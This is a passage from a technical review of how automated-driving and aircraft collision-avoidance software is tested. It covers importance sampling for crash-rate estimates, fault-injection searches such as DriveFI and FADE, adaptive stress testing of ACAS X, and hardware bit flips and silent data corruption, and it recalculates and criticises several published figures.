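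The saving in runs can disappear once the runs used to find q are counted. In the test of the other driving system, which relied on LiDAR, O'Kelly and colleagues used 100 rounds of 5,000 runs to find q and then 100,000 runs to make the estimate. For the rarest event, the standard error was 8.9 in a million. Plain simulation with all 600,000 runs would have reduced it to about 4.6 in a million. The search for q is worthwhile if other tests can reuse the result. Feng and colleagues tested a second driving model in an environment trained for the first, and still needed only about a thousandth of the usual number of runs.

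For the camera-based system, the weighted estimates were also lower than those from plain simulation at all four danger thresholds that O'Kelly and colleagues report. At one threshold, the weighted estimate was 0.019% and the plain estimate was 0.043%, a difference of about two and a half standard errors. This pattern could be due to chance, especially since the four comparisons overlap, but a q that seldom samples some of the dangerous conditions would also produce low estimates.

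Feng and colleagues checked the weights most thoroughly. They simulated 234 million drives of 400 metres in normal traffic and 3.15 million in hostile traffic. The tested car crashed in 0.32% of the hostile drives, about 20,000 times as often as in normal traffic. After weighting, the crash rate from hostile traffic matched the rate from normal traffic within the precision of the test, both in total and for each type of crash. This is good evidence that the correction works when p is known exactly, as it was here because the simulated normal traffic defined p.

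The researchers also drove a real Lincoln around two test tracks while a computer supplied virtual traffic. The estimates settled after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million expected in normal traffic. The researchers used a simplified traffic model because the full one would have required about 10,000 laps. The computer sent the virtual vehicles' positions directly to the car by radio, so the tests covered planning and control but not perception errors.

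Counting runs instead of miles allows a fairer comparison of the experiments. Some of the probabilities and savings below are estimates based on the published numbers of runs and the precision the researchers required.

| Test | Chance of the event in one ordinary run | Ordinary runs replaced by one weighted run |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, conflicts | 1 in 140 | 16 |
| Zhao and colleagues, crashes | 1 in 150,000 | 70 |
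| O'Kelly and colleagues, LiDAR-based system | 1 in 540 to 1 in 80,000 | 2 to 16, without the search for q |
| Feng and colleagues, simulated two-lane motorway | 1 in 6 million | 2,100 |
| Feng and colleagues, simulated roundabout | 1 in 300,000 | 2,400 |
| Feng and colleagues, motorway test track | 1 in 800,000 | 160,000 |

A large reduction factor doesn't necessarily mean a better method, because the factor grows as the event becomes rarer. If the pedestrian detector missed 5% of frames instead of 10%, a collision would be 64 times rarer and plain simulation would need 64 times as many runs. The 6,400 weighted runs would still be as precise, so the reduction factor would rise from 16,000 to about a million with no change in the method.

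Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, extended the approach of Feng and colleagues to whole laps of a simulated town and used it to test Autoware, a complete open-source driving system. After about 3,500 laps, they estimated that Autoware would crash three times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times as often as a human driver. The laps also exposed a bug that left the car stuck in a roundabout, and the developers fixed it. But a car that crashes about every 330 miles would soon crash in ordinary simulation too, so this experiment provides little evidence of how well the method works for a car nearly as safe as a human driver.

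*TeraSim* (2025), a paper on the simulator that Liu and colleagues used, reports 4.2 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. In that test, Autoware's planner received the true positions of surrounding objects instead of detecting them. The multiple is twice as high partly because the paper uses a lower crash rate for human drivers, 1.86 per million miles instead of 3.

Some newer platforms make traffic more aggressive but aren't designed to estimate a crash rate. In *VP-AutoTest* (2025), the surrounding vehicles become more aggressive when the tested car copes well, and the share of encounters with less than 2.5 seconds to a collision rose from 2.64% to 5.80%. Converting the higher figure to a rate on the road would require the weights p/q. Searches for failures don't yield a rate either. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived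 Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025), for example, reports that its search covered 84% of the dangerous scenarios.

### When more runs don't help

An estimate from importance sampling can be wrong because there were too few runs or because p is wrong. The first kind of error, sampling error, halves whenever the tester quadruples the number of runs. The confidence limits in all these experiments account only for sampling error.

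A wrong p, like a wrong fault rate, can't be detected from the results. Suppose the detector still misses 10% of frames overall, but after a miss it also misses the next frame half the time, as can happen when an error persists. The chance of six misses in a row is then 0.1 × 0.5⁵, or one in 320, which is more than 3,000 times the tester's estimate. Using 640,000 runs instead of 6,400 would reduce the standard error from 10% to 1%, but the tester would still report one in a million.

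A tester who discovers the mistake can keep the old runs and recalculate, since p enters only through the weights. Each of the 100 collisions then gets a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.000064, and the same 6,400 runs give an estimated collision rate of one in 320.

O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the calculated probability is meaningful only if p can be estimated. They add that their method still finds dangerous situations efficiently when p is inaccurate. Engineers looking for weaknesses to fix can therefore use a rough p, but a claim about the crash rate depends on p being accurate.

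### How far driving data reach

The usual reply is that researchers can fit p to naturalistic driving data, which are recordings of ordinary people driving normally, rather than guess it. The strongest support comes from Liu and colleagues, who compared crashes in their simulated traffic with five years of crash records from Michigan. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles and the real ones 3.00 times. The mix of crash types and road layouts was also close to that in records from Ann Arbor. This is a meaningful test because crashes happen only once in about 330,000 miles, and a model fitted only to everyday driving could easily have been wrong about their rate by a factor of ten.

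Fatal crashes are about 300 times rarer than that, at one per 99 million miles in the United States in 2013. A traffic model could match the total number of crashes and still be badly wrong about the deadly ones. The project that supplied the data for Zhao and colleagues had logged 34.9 million miles by 2015, and at the 2013 rate the expected number of fatal crashes over that distance is about a third. The lane changes they used came from only 1.3 million of those miles.

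Even their estimate for ordinary crashes relies on very little data. It implies that the simulated car crashes in about one of every 150,000 cut-ins, so a record of 174,000 cut-ins would contain about one severe enough to cause a crash. Estimates for more severe cut-ins depend on the curve the researchers chose to extend the data. They tried two curves for how quickly the gap was closing, an exponential and a Pareto. These fitted almost equally well, differing by 0.23% on a standard measure of fit, and the researchers chose the exponential for simplicity.

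The choice of curve can matter a great deal in the tail. If an exponential curve and a mildly heavy-tailed Pareto curve have the same average, the exponential puts 5.0% of cases beyond three times that average and the Pareto puts 5.6% there. Beyond fifteen times the average, the exponential predicts one case in 3.3 million and the Pareto one in 18,000. With a large data set, we can tell these two curves apart by their middle sections, but we cannot check any curve beyond the most extreme observation in the data.

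Data on human drivers also omit some conditions, and collecting more miles of the same kind would not add them. O'Kelly and colleagues note that their recordings do not show how people behave around automated cars. Feng and colleagues modelled traffic and road layout but not the weather, and Liu and colleagues tested in dry daytime conditions with a speed limit of 30 miles an hour. The agreement with Michigan's crash records therefore supports p for people driving among other people, but only indirectly for people driving around automated cars.

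Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways of reducing test mileage and found that all had substantial shortcomings and none could fully replace driving on real roads. In *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2021) doubt that anyone can show a simulation to be accurate enough to estimate real-world risk. They recommend assuming the worst wherever the data can't justify a model. A car that passes under those assumptions would still pass whatever the unknown part of p turns out to be.

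The worst case may be too pessimistic to be useful. A tester who knows only that the detector misses 10% of frames can conclude only that the car's chance of failing to see a pedestrian is between one in a million, if misses are independent, and one in ten, if they all come in long runs. The tester could narrow this range by recording how often one miss follows another, but not by running more simulations.

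## Searching for the faults that cause crashes

Engineers who want to fix a car's weaknesses can look for dangerous faults without knowing how often those faults occur. The injector can usually produce too many faults to try them all. When Jha and colleagues tested Apollo, their injector could corrupt the software's outputs in 41 ways, such as setting the throttle to its maximum or deleting an obstacle. Each simulated drive had 2,400 camera frames, a little over five minutes of driving, and a fault could occur in any of them. One drive therefore had 98,400 possible single-frame faults, each needing its own simulation.

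Safety engineers can shorten such a list by hand. In *Fault Injection method for Safety and Controllability Evaluation of Automated Driving*, Juez Uriagereka, Lattarulo and colleagues began with a safety analysis of an urban vehicle's steering and injected only the faults it identified. They made each fault last progressively longer and compared every run with a fault-free one. The steering could cope with a satellite-positioning failure for 177 milliseconds before the vehicle went out of control, defined as drifting more than 0.655 metres sideways. Selecting faults by hand works for one function in one situation, here steering through a bend at a city junction, but no analyst can foresee which of 98,400 combinations of fault and moment will matter.

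Jha and colleagues automated the choice with a tool called DriveFI. It predicts the effect of every fault with a statistical model that takes little compute, then simulates only the faults predicted to be dangerous. Later tools followed DriveFI in using some kind of guide to choose which simulations to run.

### How DriveFI chooses a fault

DriveFI judges danger by a single quantity:

safety margin = safe distance − stopping distance

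The safe distance is how far the car can travel before it hits the nearest object. The stopping distance is how far it would travel if it braked as hard as is comfortable for passengers, with the steering wheel held still. DriveFI calculates the margin between these distances along and across the road, and treats the edges of the lane as objects so that leaving the lane also counts as dangerous.

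For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If a pedestrian is 43 metres ahead, the margin is 3 metres, and it will still be 3 metres one frame later if the car starts braking now. But if a fault applies full throttle for that frame and the car speeds up at 3 metres per second squared, it will be travelling at 20.4 metres per second and need 41.6 metres to stop. The pedestrian will be 40.3 metres away, so the margin will be −1.3 metres.

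DriveFI first simulates the drive without faults and records the software's main variables in every frame. It then uses a Bayesian network to predict what each fault would have done in each frame. A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, together with a probability distribution for each variable given its causes. Here the arrows follow the flow of data through the driving stack, for example from detected objects to planned commands, and from those to the throttle. The network spans three consecutive frames, and each variable follows a bell curve whose average is a weighted sum of its causes.

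Jha and colleagues fitted the weights to simulated drives with and without injected faults. They needed the drives with faults because some variables hardly change when nothing is wrong, so normal drives alone would not show what happens when those variables do change. They injected each fault 20 to 50 times, at random moments.

To predict the effect of a fault, DriveFI sets the corrupted variable to its faulty value and ignores the variable's usual causes. Variables that the fault cannot affect keep their recorded values. The network then predicts the most likely speed, heading and steering angle one frame later, and DriveFI uses the equations of motion to calculate a stopping distance from them. If the margin was positive in the recording but the predicted margin is zero or less, DriveFI shortlists the fault. It then simulates each shortlisted fault to check the prediction.

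The network only approximates the software. Weighted sums cannot represent abrupt decisions, such as braking hard only once an obstacle is within 30 metres. The prediction also covers only the next frame, so the shortlist can leave out faults whose effects build up slowly.

### What the search found

The search covered three drives with Apollo, which together had 7,200 frames and 295,200 possible faults. DriveFI shortlisted 561 of these faults, and 460 of those (82%) led to a hazard when simulated. About 95% of the hazards were pedestrian accidents, and the rest were lane departures. In the median run with a shortlisted fault, the car came within 0.32 metres of the nearest obstacle in its path, compared with 11.19 metres in one of the drives without faults.

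All 460 hazardous faults fell within 68 frames, or nine seconds out of 16 minutes of driving. One drive had no dangerous frames because nothing else was in the car's lane. In another, the dangerous moments came when the software first detected a pedestrian and when the car began to brake. The third drive also had dangerous moments in bends. Apollo tends to follow the vehicle in front if the lane markings disappear, and in those bends there was no vehicle to follow.

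Of the shortlisted faults that threatened a collision or lane departure, 24% affected the throttle command, 18% the input to the speed and steering controller, and 15% the obstacle's class after sensor fusion. More than half of the 41 fault types never appeared on the shortlist.

Random injection had found much less. None of the 2,400 bit flips in DriveAV's graphics processor made the car unsafe. Jha and colleagues also report about 5,000 random injections over several weeks that caused no hazards. That figure must cover only faults lasting one frame, because some longer faults did cause hazards. In one run, the injector held the throttle at its maximum for 30 frames, or four seconds, and the car could not stop in time.

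### How much faster the search was

Jha and colleagues report that DriveFI was 3,690 times faster than trying every fault. They assume nine minutes per simulation, so 98,400 faults would take 615 days, and they divide this by the four hours that the search took. (Elsewhere they give 272 days for the same list.)

The two times don't cover the same work. The 615 days are for one drive, while the four hours appear to cover all three drives that produced the shortlist of 561 faults. Correcting this alone would make DriveFI look even faster. But the four hours include only the predictions. They exclude the time spent on the injections used to fit the network, and the 54 hours of simulation needed to identify the 460 shortlisted faults that were hazardous.

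The 54 hours average 5.8 minutes per simulation. At that speed, simulating all 295,200 faults would take about 28,400 hours, or more than three years. The table uses the 5.8-minute average except in the first row, and assumes 820 to 2,050 training injections, which is 20 to 50 for each of the 41 fault types.

| What the comparison includes | Trying every fault | DriveFI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
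| Published figure: one drive, predictions only | 14,760 hours | 4 hours | 3,690 |
| Three drives, predictions only | 28,400 hours | 4 hours | 7,100 |
| Adding the simulations of shortlisted faults | 28,400 hours | 58 hours | 490 |
| Adding one set of training injections | 28,400 hours | 137 to 255 hours | 110 to 210 |
| Adding a separate set for each drive | 28,400 hours | 295 to 650 hours | 44 to 96 |

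A realistic speed-up is therefore somewhere between 40 and 200. That is still large, and it could grow if engineers reuse the network for further drives. After a software update, though, they would at least have to check that the network still predicts how the new version behaves.

Ordinary fault injection samples from the list instead of trying every fault, so 615 days is the worst case, as Jha and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. If 460 of the 295,200 faults are hazardous, a tester who draws faults at random should find the first hazard after about 640 runs on average, fewer than the 820 or more injections needed to train the network. DriveFI therefore has no clear advantage in finding the first hazard, though it is much faster at finding hundreds of them.

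### Why random injection found nothing

At one hazard per 640 runs, 5,000 random draws from the list that DriveFI searched should have produced about eight hazards, and the chance of producing none would be about one in 2,400. The 5,000 random injections produced none, so they were almost certainly not random draws from that list.

The 5,000 appear to include the 2,400 bit flips, which were a different kind of fault in a different driving system. DriveAV also has the separate network for detecting drivable space, which Apollo lacks. Jha and colleagues spread their other injections over six drives, only three with Apollo. If the three Apollo drives received half of the remaining 2,600 injections, the expected number of hazards falls to two, and the chance of finding none rises to 13%. Some of these injections used random values instead of the extreme ones on DriveFI's list, which would reduce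 the expected number further.

The contrast between zero and 460 hazards is therefore weak evidence of how well random injection works. A fair test would inject 5,000 faults drawn at random from the same 295,200. It would take 20 days on one machine and would typically find about eight hazards.

Random injections can also reveal weaknesses without causing a hazard. Jha and colleagues counted the runs in which the car came closer to an obstacle, or strayed further from the centre of its lane, than in any fault-free run. By this measure, Apollo was most sensitive to faults in the steering angle (46% of runs) and the lane type (43%), followed by the obstacle class (10%) and the throttle (7%).

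### Finding failures and estimating their rate

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* separates the tasks of finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure.

According to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), the probability of failure matters for acceptance and certification. DriveFI only finds failures.

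The 82% hazard rate among shortlisted faults measures how well the network predicts, not how likely a fault in service is to cause a hazard, because DriveFI chose both the fault and the moment. The 2,400 random bit flips are better evidence of that likelihood. None of them caused a hazard, so by the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that at most one random bit flip in 800 makes DriveAV unsafe on those drives.

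Turning the 460 hazards into a rate requires knowing how often each fault occurs and when. Suppose that one of the 41 corruptions, all equally likely, occurs in Apollo once in 10,000 hours of driving like these three drives. If it occurs at a random moment, the hazards that DriveFI found would occur about once in 6.4 million hours. If it always occurs during one of the 68 dangerous frames, one corruption in six causes a hazard, so a hazard would occur once in 61,000 hours. The second case is extreme, but the software first detects a pedestrian in some of those frames, and a detector may well be least reliable at that point.

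The search also doesn't show how many hazardous faults it missed, because DriveFI never simulated the 294,639 faults it rejected. Reweighting can't solve this problem, since the rejected faults had no chance of being simulated and so have no results to weight. In their review of search methods, Zhang and colleagues list coverage of the possible scenarios as an open problem.

A tester could estimate how many hazards the search missed by simulating a random sample of the rejected faults. If 3,000 runs, which would take 12 days, found no hazards, the tester could be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the rejected faults are hazardous. The search could still have missed up to 295 hazards, compared with the 460 it found. The search and the sample together would show that between 0.16% and 0.26% of all faults on the list are hazardous, which the search alone could not establish.

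### The likeliest path to a failure

DriveFI gives the same importance to a fault that occurs once a century as to one that occurs every day. Adaptive stress testing instead searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb, descend or hold their height. In these tests, a failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

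In each simulated encounter, the search program varies how the pilots fly when they are not following a warning. It learns by trial and error to maximise a score:

score = Σ_t log p(x_t | s_t) + R if the aircraft nearly collide, or − d if they don't

x_t is the disturbance at time t, such as a sudden turn, and p(x_t | s_t) is its probability density given the current situation s_t. R is a fixed reward and d is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point. The penalty d steers the search towards near-collisions even before it has found one. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among paths that end in a near-collision, the highest score goes to the likeliest.

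The program only picks the seeds for the simulator's random number generator, and needs no access to the inside of ACAS X. It can replay any path by reusing the same seeds. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that picking seeds avoids having to control the simulator's complicated models of sensors, aircraft and pilots one by one.

Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found near-collisions in 18. Random simulation with the same computing time found none. They also found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. In some of these, the aircraft exchanged conflicting messages in pairs and all three received the same instruction, so they approached each other without separating vertically. The developers already knew of this flaw and were working on it.

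The program was trying to make the aircraft collide, so the 18% isn't a collision rate. Lee and colleagues take the actual probabilities from separate simulations of ordinary encounters. ACAS X had a near-collision in one out of 5,700 encounters in a set of six million, one in 2,800 in a set of 75 million, and one in 53 in a set of 100,000. The software version was the same each time, so the hundredfold difference comes from the choice of encounters.

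The search also reports a probability density for each path, such as 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Lee and colleagues describe this as an unnormalised measure of likelihood. Its value depends on the units (measuring turns in radians instead of degrees would change it), so nobody can convert it directly into failures per hour.

Even the true probability of the most likely path could greatly understate the total risk. Suppose one path to a collision has a probability of one in a million, and 5,000 other paths each have a probability of one in ten million. The search returns the first path, but the others together are 500 times as likely. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) makes the related criticism that methods for finding failures tend to converge on one failure and leave the others unexplored.

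A wrong probability model can also lead the search to the wrong failure. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent over time. In the earlier example of the pedestrian detector, that assumption put the probability of six misses in a row at one in a million, but it was actually one in 320 because misses persisted. The search would therefore choose a different failure with a probability of one in 10,000, even though the six misses are about 30 times more likely.

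Lee and colleagues mention an error of this kind in their own model. In some near-collisions, a pilot suddenly climbed or dived towards another aircraft. In reality, ACAS X would already have alerted the pilots to nearby traffic, making such blunders rarer, but the simulator left out this effect.

The search found no near-collision in the other 82 encounters between two aircraft. Lee and colleagues point out that either none was reachable or the search failed to find one. Giving the search more computing time did increase the number of near-collisions it found.

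Searches can be more informative when they compare two systems. Lee and colleagues looked for encounters in which ACAS X failed and its predecessor, TCAS, did not, and then for the reverse. With equal effort, they found 28 near-collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with TCAS. ACAS X was also safer in ordinary simulations, but the ratio of 39 to 28 does not measure how much safer it is.

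Estimating the probability of failure could make separate searches for failures unnecessary. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that a good estimate requires finding failures, and that the results then show which failure is most likely. The argument is good when the tester knows how likely each disturbance is. A tester who doesn't know this can still find dangerous faults by searching.

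### Searching among camera and LiDAR faults

DriveFI corrupts the software's outputs, so an engineer who finds a dangerous fault may not know what could cause it. FADE, the tool described in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, starts from physical causes instead. It simulates 16 kinds of camera fault, including a cracked lens and snow on the glass, and eight kinds of LiDAR fault, including a knocked mounting and interference from other cars' lasers. It also combines faults that share a cause, such as strong light that blinds both sensors.

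Each fault has adjustable settings, such as the length, angle and transparency of rain streaks on the lens. FADE starts with random settings and improves them with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most dangerous versions, mixes their settings and makes small random changes. It runs every scenario with and without the fault. A version scores highly if the fault brings the car closer in time to a collision and pushes it further from its normal path. FADE reports a violation only if the fault-free run was safe, which excludes crashes that would have happened anyway.

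The researchers tested Apollo in 100 scenarios for each fault and repeated the experiment ten times. A tilted LiDAR caused an average of 95 violations per experiment, while a tilted camera caused 0.6. Apollo relies on LiDAR for distances, and a tilted LiDAR puts every object in the wrong place. Among the camera faults, a cracked lens caused 34.2 violations and mist caused 0.2. The researchers also found that a reddish tint made Apollo mistake green traffic lights for red, and a yellowish tint made it mistake yellow lights for green.

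Besides crashes, these violations include blocking another road user, speeding, running a red light and failing to reach the destination, so a car could commit a violation by pulling over safely after detecting a broken sensor. The researchers leave the severity of violations to later work.

The counts also depend heavily on how the tester models each fault. The researchers ran the same search in the same scenarios using simpler sensor corruptions from an existing benchmark. Excess brightness caused 9.6 violations in the benchmark's version and 28.1 in FADE's, while misaligned sensors caused 52.5 and 95.9 respectively. The researchers take this as evidence that FADE is better at finding violations, and it is. But a tester who wants to know how dangerous a misaligned sensor is would get two very different answers, and the counts don't show which version is closer to what happens on the road.

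When the researchers replaced the genetic algorithm with random settings, they found fewer violations but still found every kind of LiDAR fault that could cause one. Random injection did better here than in the DriveFI experiments, perhaps because a tilted LiDAR stays tilted for more than one frame. A lasting fault will eventually coincide with a dangerous moment, so the tester has less need to choose when to inject it.

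FADE's strongest evidence comes from a real vehicle running Apollo. The researchers tried to reproduce violations chosen at random from the simulations. They covered part of the camera lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, tilted and shifted the LiDAR, and shone a bright torch at the sensors. Cardboard boxes represented other road users. On average, 60% of the violations recurred with the covered lens, about 80% with the tilted or shifted LiDAR, and 92% with the torch.

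These percentages, which the researchers call failure rates, are the shares of simulated failures that also happened in reality. With the covered lens, two in five simulated failures did not happen in reality. The researchers tested only faults that had caused many violations in simulation, so the experiment could not reveal faults that are harmless in the simulator but dangerous on the road. FADE also does not estimate how often any of the faults occur. Its score, unlike that of adaptive stress testing, has no term for likelihood, so the search favours the worst rain within the allowed range, however rare that rain is.

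### Learning which fault to inject next

Recent work relies more on machine learning to choose the faults. *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (2025) uses a learned fault injector to train automated vehicles that merge onto a motorway together. The paper argues that vehicles trained with random faults may learn to handle minor errors but remain vulnerable to critical ones. Its injector learns how much to distort one vehicle's view of another, but the two vehicles are chosen at random so that the injector can't attack the same weak pair every time. Because the aim is to train better vehicles, the faults don't need to occur at realistic rates.

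*FaultGene* tackles a different cost, using a language model to write the fault tests that engineers would otherwise prepare by hand.

*RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) proposes testing car chips with reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error learning. After each injection, a program would choose the next fault, and its reward would be the gain in diagnostic coverage divided by the cost of the injection. Diagnostic coverage is roughly the share of dangerous hardware faults that a chip's safety mechanisms catch. The paper argues that a fixed plan explores complicated chips poorly and can't adapt to what earlier injections reveal.

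The reward could bias the result if the program calculates coverage from the faults it has injected so far. Suppose a chip catches 99% of one kind of fault and 60% of another, and both are equally common in service, so its true coverage is 79.5%. A program rewarded for raising measured coverage would learn to favour the first kind. If it injected nine of those for every one of the second kind, it would report 95.1%. Engineers could correct this by weighting the coverage of each kind by how often that kind occurs in service, as in stratified sampling.

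## How closely injected hardware and software faults match real ones

A bit flip caused by radiation comes closer to being random and independent than any other fault that can affect a car's computer. A particle passes through a chip and changes a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse. Its path doesn't depend on what the car is doing or where the last particle went. The chip is undamaged, so the error lasts only until the software overwrites the bit.

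Fault injection usually copies this event. A tool pauses the software at a random instruction, flips one random bit in memory or a register, lets the software continue, and compares the output with that of a fault-free run. Many flips change nothing, and some crash or freeze the software. Engineers worry most about silent data corruption, in which the software finishes normally with a wrong result and nothing signals an error.

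Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk (2015) argue in *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors* that injecting one bit flip per run is enough, because two in the same run are so unlikely. In the field data they use, memory has 0.057 flips per million bits per billion hours. At that rate, a program that occupies one megabyte for one second has about one chance in 7.5 trillion of a flip, and two flips are trillions of times less likely still. A car with 16 gigabytes of memory would have a flip about once in 137,000 hours, and a million such cars, each driving an hour a day, would have about seven flips a day in total.

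Error-correcting memory repairs most bit flips. It stores check bits alongside the data, typically 8 for every 64 data bits, and uses them to correct any single flipped bit and to detect two. A tester who injects single flips that the car's memory would have corrected overstates the risk. The memory does not correct flips in unprotected registers and logic, or particle strikes that flip several neighbouring bits at once.

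Sangchoolie, Pattabiraman and Karlsson (2021), in *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Single and Multiple Bit-Flip*, cite predictions that multiple bit flips will become more common as transistors shrink and voltages fall, which raises doubts about injecting only single flips. Yang, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *GPU Reliability Assessment*, defend single-flip injection because single flips still account for most of the total vulnerability, and because the extra flips from one strike fall in adjacent cells, not in unrelated parts of the program. This defence is fair for the unprotected hardware they studied. In protected memory, the rare multiple flips matter more because the protection stops single flips.

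### Sampling the flips and counting the failures

Trying every bit at every moment is impossible. For the one-megabyte program it would take 8.4 million billion runs, or 266 million years at one second each. Testers therefore draw a random sample, whose margin of error is

margin = z × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of flips that cause a failure, n is the number of injections, and z is 2.58 for 99% confidence. Yang and colleagues used 3,000 injections per experiment, which gives a margin of at most 2.35 percentage points. That is precise enough if half of all flips cause failures. If only 1% do, the margin is about 0.47 points, nearly half the estimate itself, and narrowing it to a tenth of the estimate would take about 66,000 injections.

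The share of harmless flips can also mislead a tester comparing two programs. Schirmeier and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny program that stores the two letters of "Hi" and reads them back. It runs for eight processor cycles and uses 16 bits, so there are 128 possible flips. Of these, 48 corrupt the output, which gives a coverage of 62.5%. They then add four instructions at the start that do nothing. This raises the number of possible flips to 192, but only the same 48 are harmful, so coverage rises to 75% even though the program is no safer.

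Something similar happened when Schirmeier and colleagues added a real protective mechanism, checksums and duplicate copies of critical data, to a test program called SYNC2. Coverage rose from 87.07% to 98.76%, but the protected version ran 32 times as long and used nearly twice as much memory, so radiation had 61 times as many chances to flip a bit during each run. The share of flips that were harmful fell only to about a tenth, so the protected program would fail almost six times as often as the original. In another program, whose running time hardly changed, the same mechanism made failures about 1,600 times rarer.

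SYNC2's protection improved the coverage term in the hazard-rate formula but raised the fault rate by much more. Schirmeier and colleagues recommend comparing the total number of harmful flips instead of the percentage.

A bit flip has the same effect at any moment between the software writing a value and reading it, so testers commonly inject only one fault for the whole interval. This distorts the coverage percentage too, unless they weight each result by the length of its interval, because radiation is more likely to hit a value that stays in memory longer. Without the weights, the coverage of the original SYNC2 came out at 53.83% instead of 87.07%.

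Results from different research groups are even harder to compare. *Towards a Fault-Injection Benchmarking Suite* (Wang, Thunig and Schirmeier, 2024) notes that the field has no agreed set of test programs, so researchers borrow programs from other areas.

### Checking injection against particle beams and detailed simulation

Engineers can check injected flips against real ones by running a chip in a particle beam, which causes flips far faster than natural radiation and reaches parts of the chip that an injection tool cannot. Unlike the oven used to age chips, the beam accelerates every flip by the same factor, so dividing the failure rate measured in the beam by that factor gives the natural rate. Beam tests are expensive, however, and the tester can't choose which bit to hit, or hit the same one again to find out what went wrong.

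Beam testing and fault injection work well together. The beam test measures how often a chip's cells flip, and injection estimates the chance that a flip causes a failure. For eight programs on two ARM processors, failure rates estimated this way were on average less than 20% too high on one chip and less than 35% too low on the other. These errors are small compared with those from guessing a fault rate, which can be off by a factor of ten or a thousand.

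Software-only injection matches real faults less closely. It corrupts only the values that instructions write to registers. Yang and colleagues compared a software injector on an Nvidia GPU with a detailed simulation of a closely matched GPU. In the simulation, a flip could hit any bit in the registers, shared memory or data caches, whether or not the program was using that bit. The software runs were much faster, taking 10 machine days compared with 1,258 for the simulation.

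Yang and colleagues then ranked 11 programs by how often a flip caused a failure. Software injection and detailed simulation disagreed about the order of 23 of the 55 pairs, or 42%; random guessing would get about half wrong. One program, LUD, silently produced wrong results in 74% of the software injections but hardly ever in the detailed simulation. The software results alone would make it the first program to protect.

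They also tested a heavy form of protection that runs each computation three times and takes the majority result. With the software injector, this eliminated silent corruption. In the detailed simulation, some silent corruption remained, there were more crashes, and the protected programs often had a higher overall failure rate than the unprotected ones. Yang and colleagues treat the detailed simulation as the truth, although it is also a model and covers only storage, not arithmetic circuits. Even so, it is hard to see how a method that doesn't inject faults into the caches could measure the effects of radiation on them.

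Injection can support a usable failure rate for radiation-induced bit flips if the tester takes the flip rate from beam tests or field data, spreads the flips over the actual hardware, and leaves out those that error correction repairs. Jha and colleagues injected 2,400 GPU bit flips without making the car unsafe. That result is evidence about transient faults like these, but it is weak evidence about a GPU with a permanent defect.

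### One defect can corrupt thousands of values

A worn or badly made circuit keeps producing errors and can affect many calculations. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a modern Nvidia data-centre GPU down to its individual logic gates. In each run, they fixed one point in the circuit permanently at 0 or 1, then compared the program's output with that of a fault-free run. The 63 test programs did additions, multiplications and the matrix calculations that neural networks depend on. The experiment used more than three million hours of simulator time.

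About 25,000 runs ended in silent corruption, with some 600 million wrong values. One defect produced an average of 24,000 wrong values, whereas a typical software injector corrupts one. About half of the wrong values had become zero. Most of the rest had flipped bits, and fewer than 40% of those had only one flipped bit. Only 1% of the wrong values were infinities or "not a number" codes, which are the easiest for software to notice.

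The damage also depended on the defect's location. Faults in the circuits that schedule work often corrupted 20% to 75% of the output of one GPU processing block, mostly by turning values into zeros. Faults in the arithmetic circuits corrupted fewer values. Many errors recurred at regular intervals in memory, such as every eighth or sixteenth position, because the GPU processes data in fixed groups. Losing half a layer's output in every camera frame may cause a neural network to fail even if it can tolerate one wrong number among millions.

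These percentages apply only to the simulated defects. Tung and colleagues spread the faults evenly over the circuit, whereas real defects may be concentrated in some parts. The large share of zeros is also partly due to the set-up, because the output memory contained zeros at the start and a calculation that never ran left a zero there. In a car, a skipped calculation might instead leave the result from the previous frame, which would look plausible.

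### Faulty chips keep making errors

Data-centre operators have found chips like this in service. Meta tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of processors that silently corrupted data (*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, 2021). In the same year, Google reported a few faulty cores per several thousand machines. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested more than a million processors at Alibaba over 32 months and found 361 faulty ones per million (*Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, 2023). Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues estimate about 1,000 per million at Google, with a range of 318 to 1,857 across 11 hardware platforms (*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, 2025). They consider these figures lower bounds because the tests miss some faulty chips.

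The estimates agree to within a factor of about three, which is close for companies with different chips and tests. If car chips are similar, all of the estimates are too high to ignore in a large fleet of cars. However, they count faulty chips, and how many errors occur depends on how often each faulty chip makes one.

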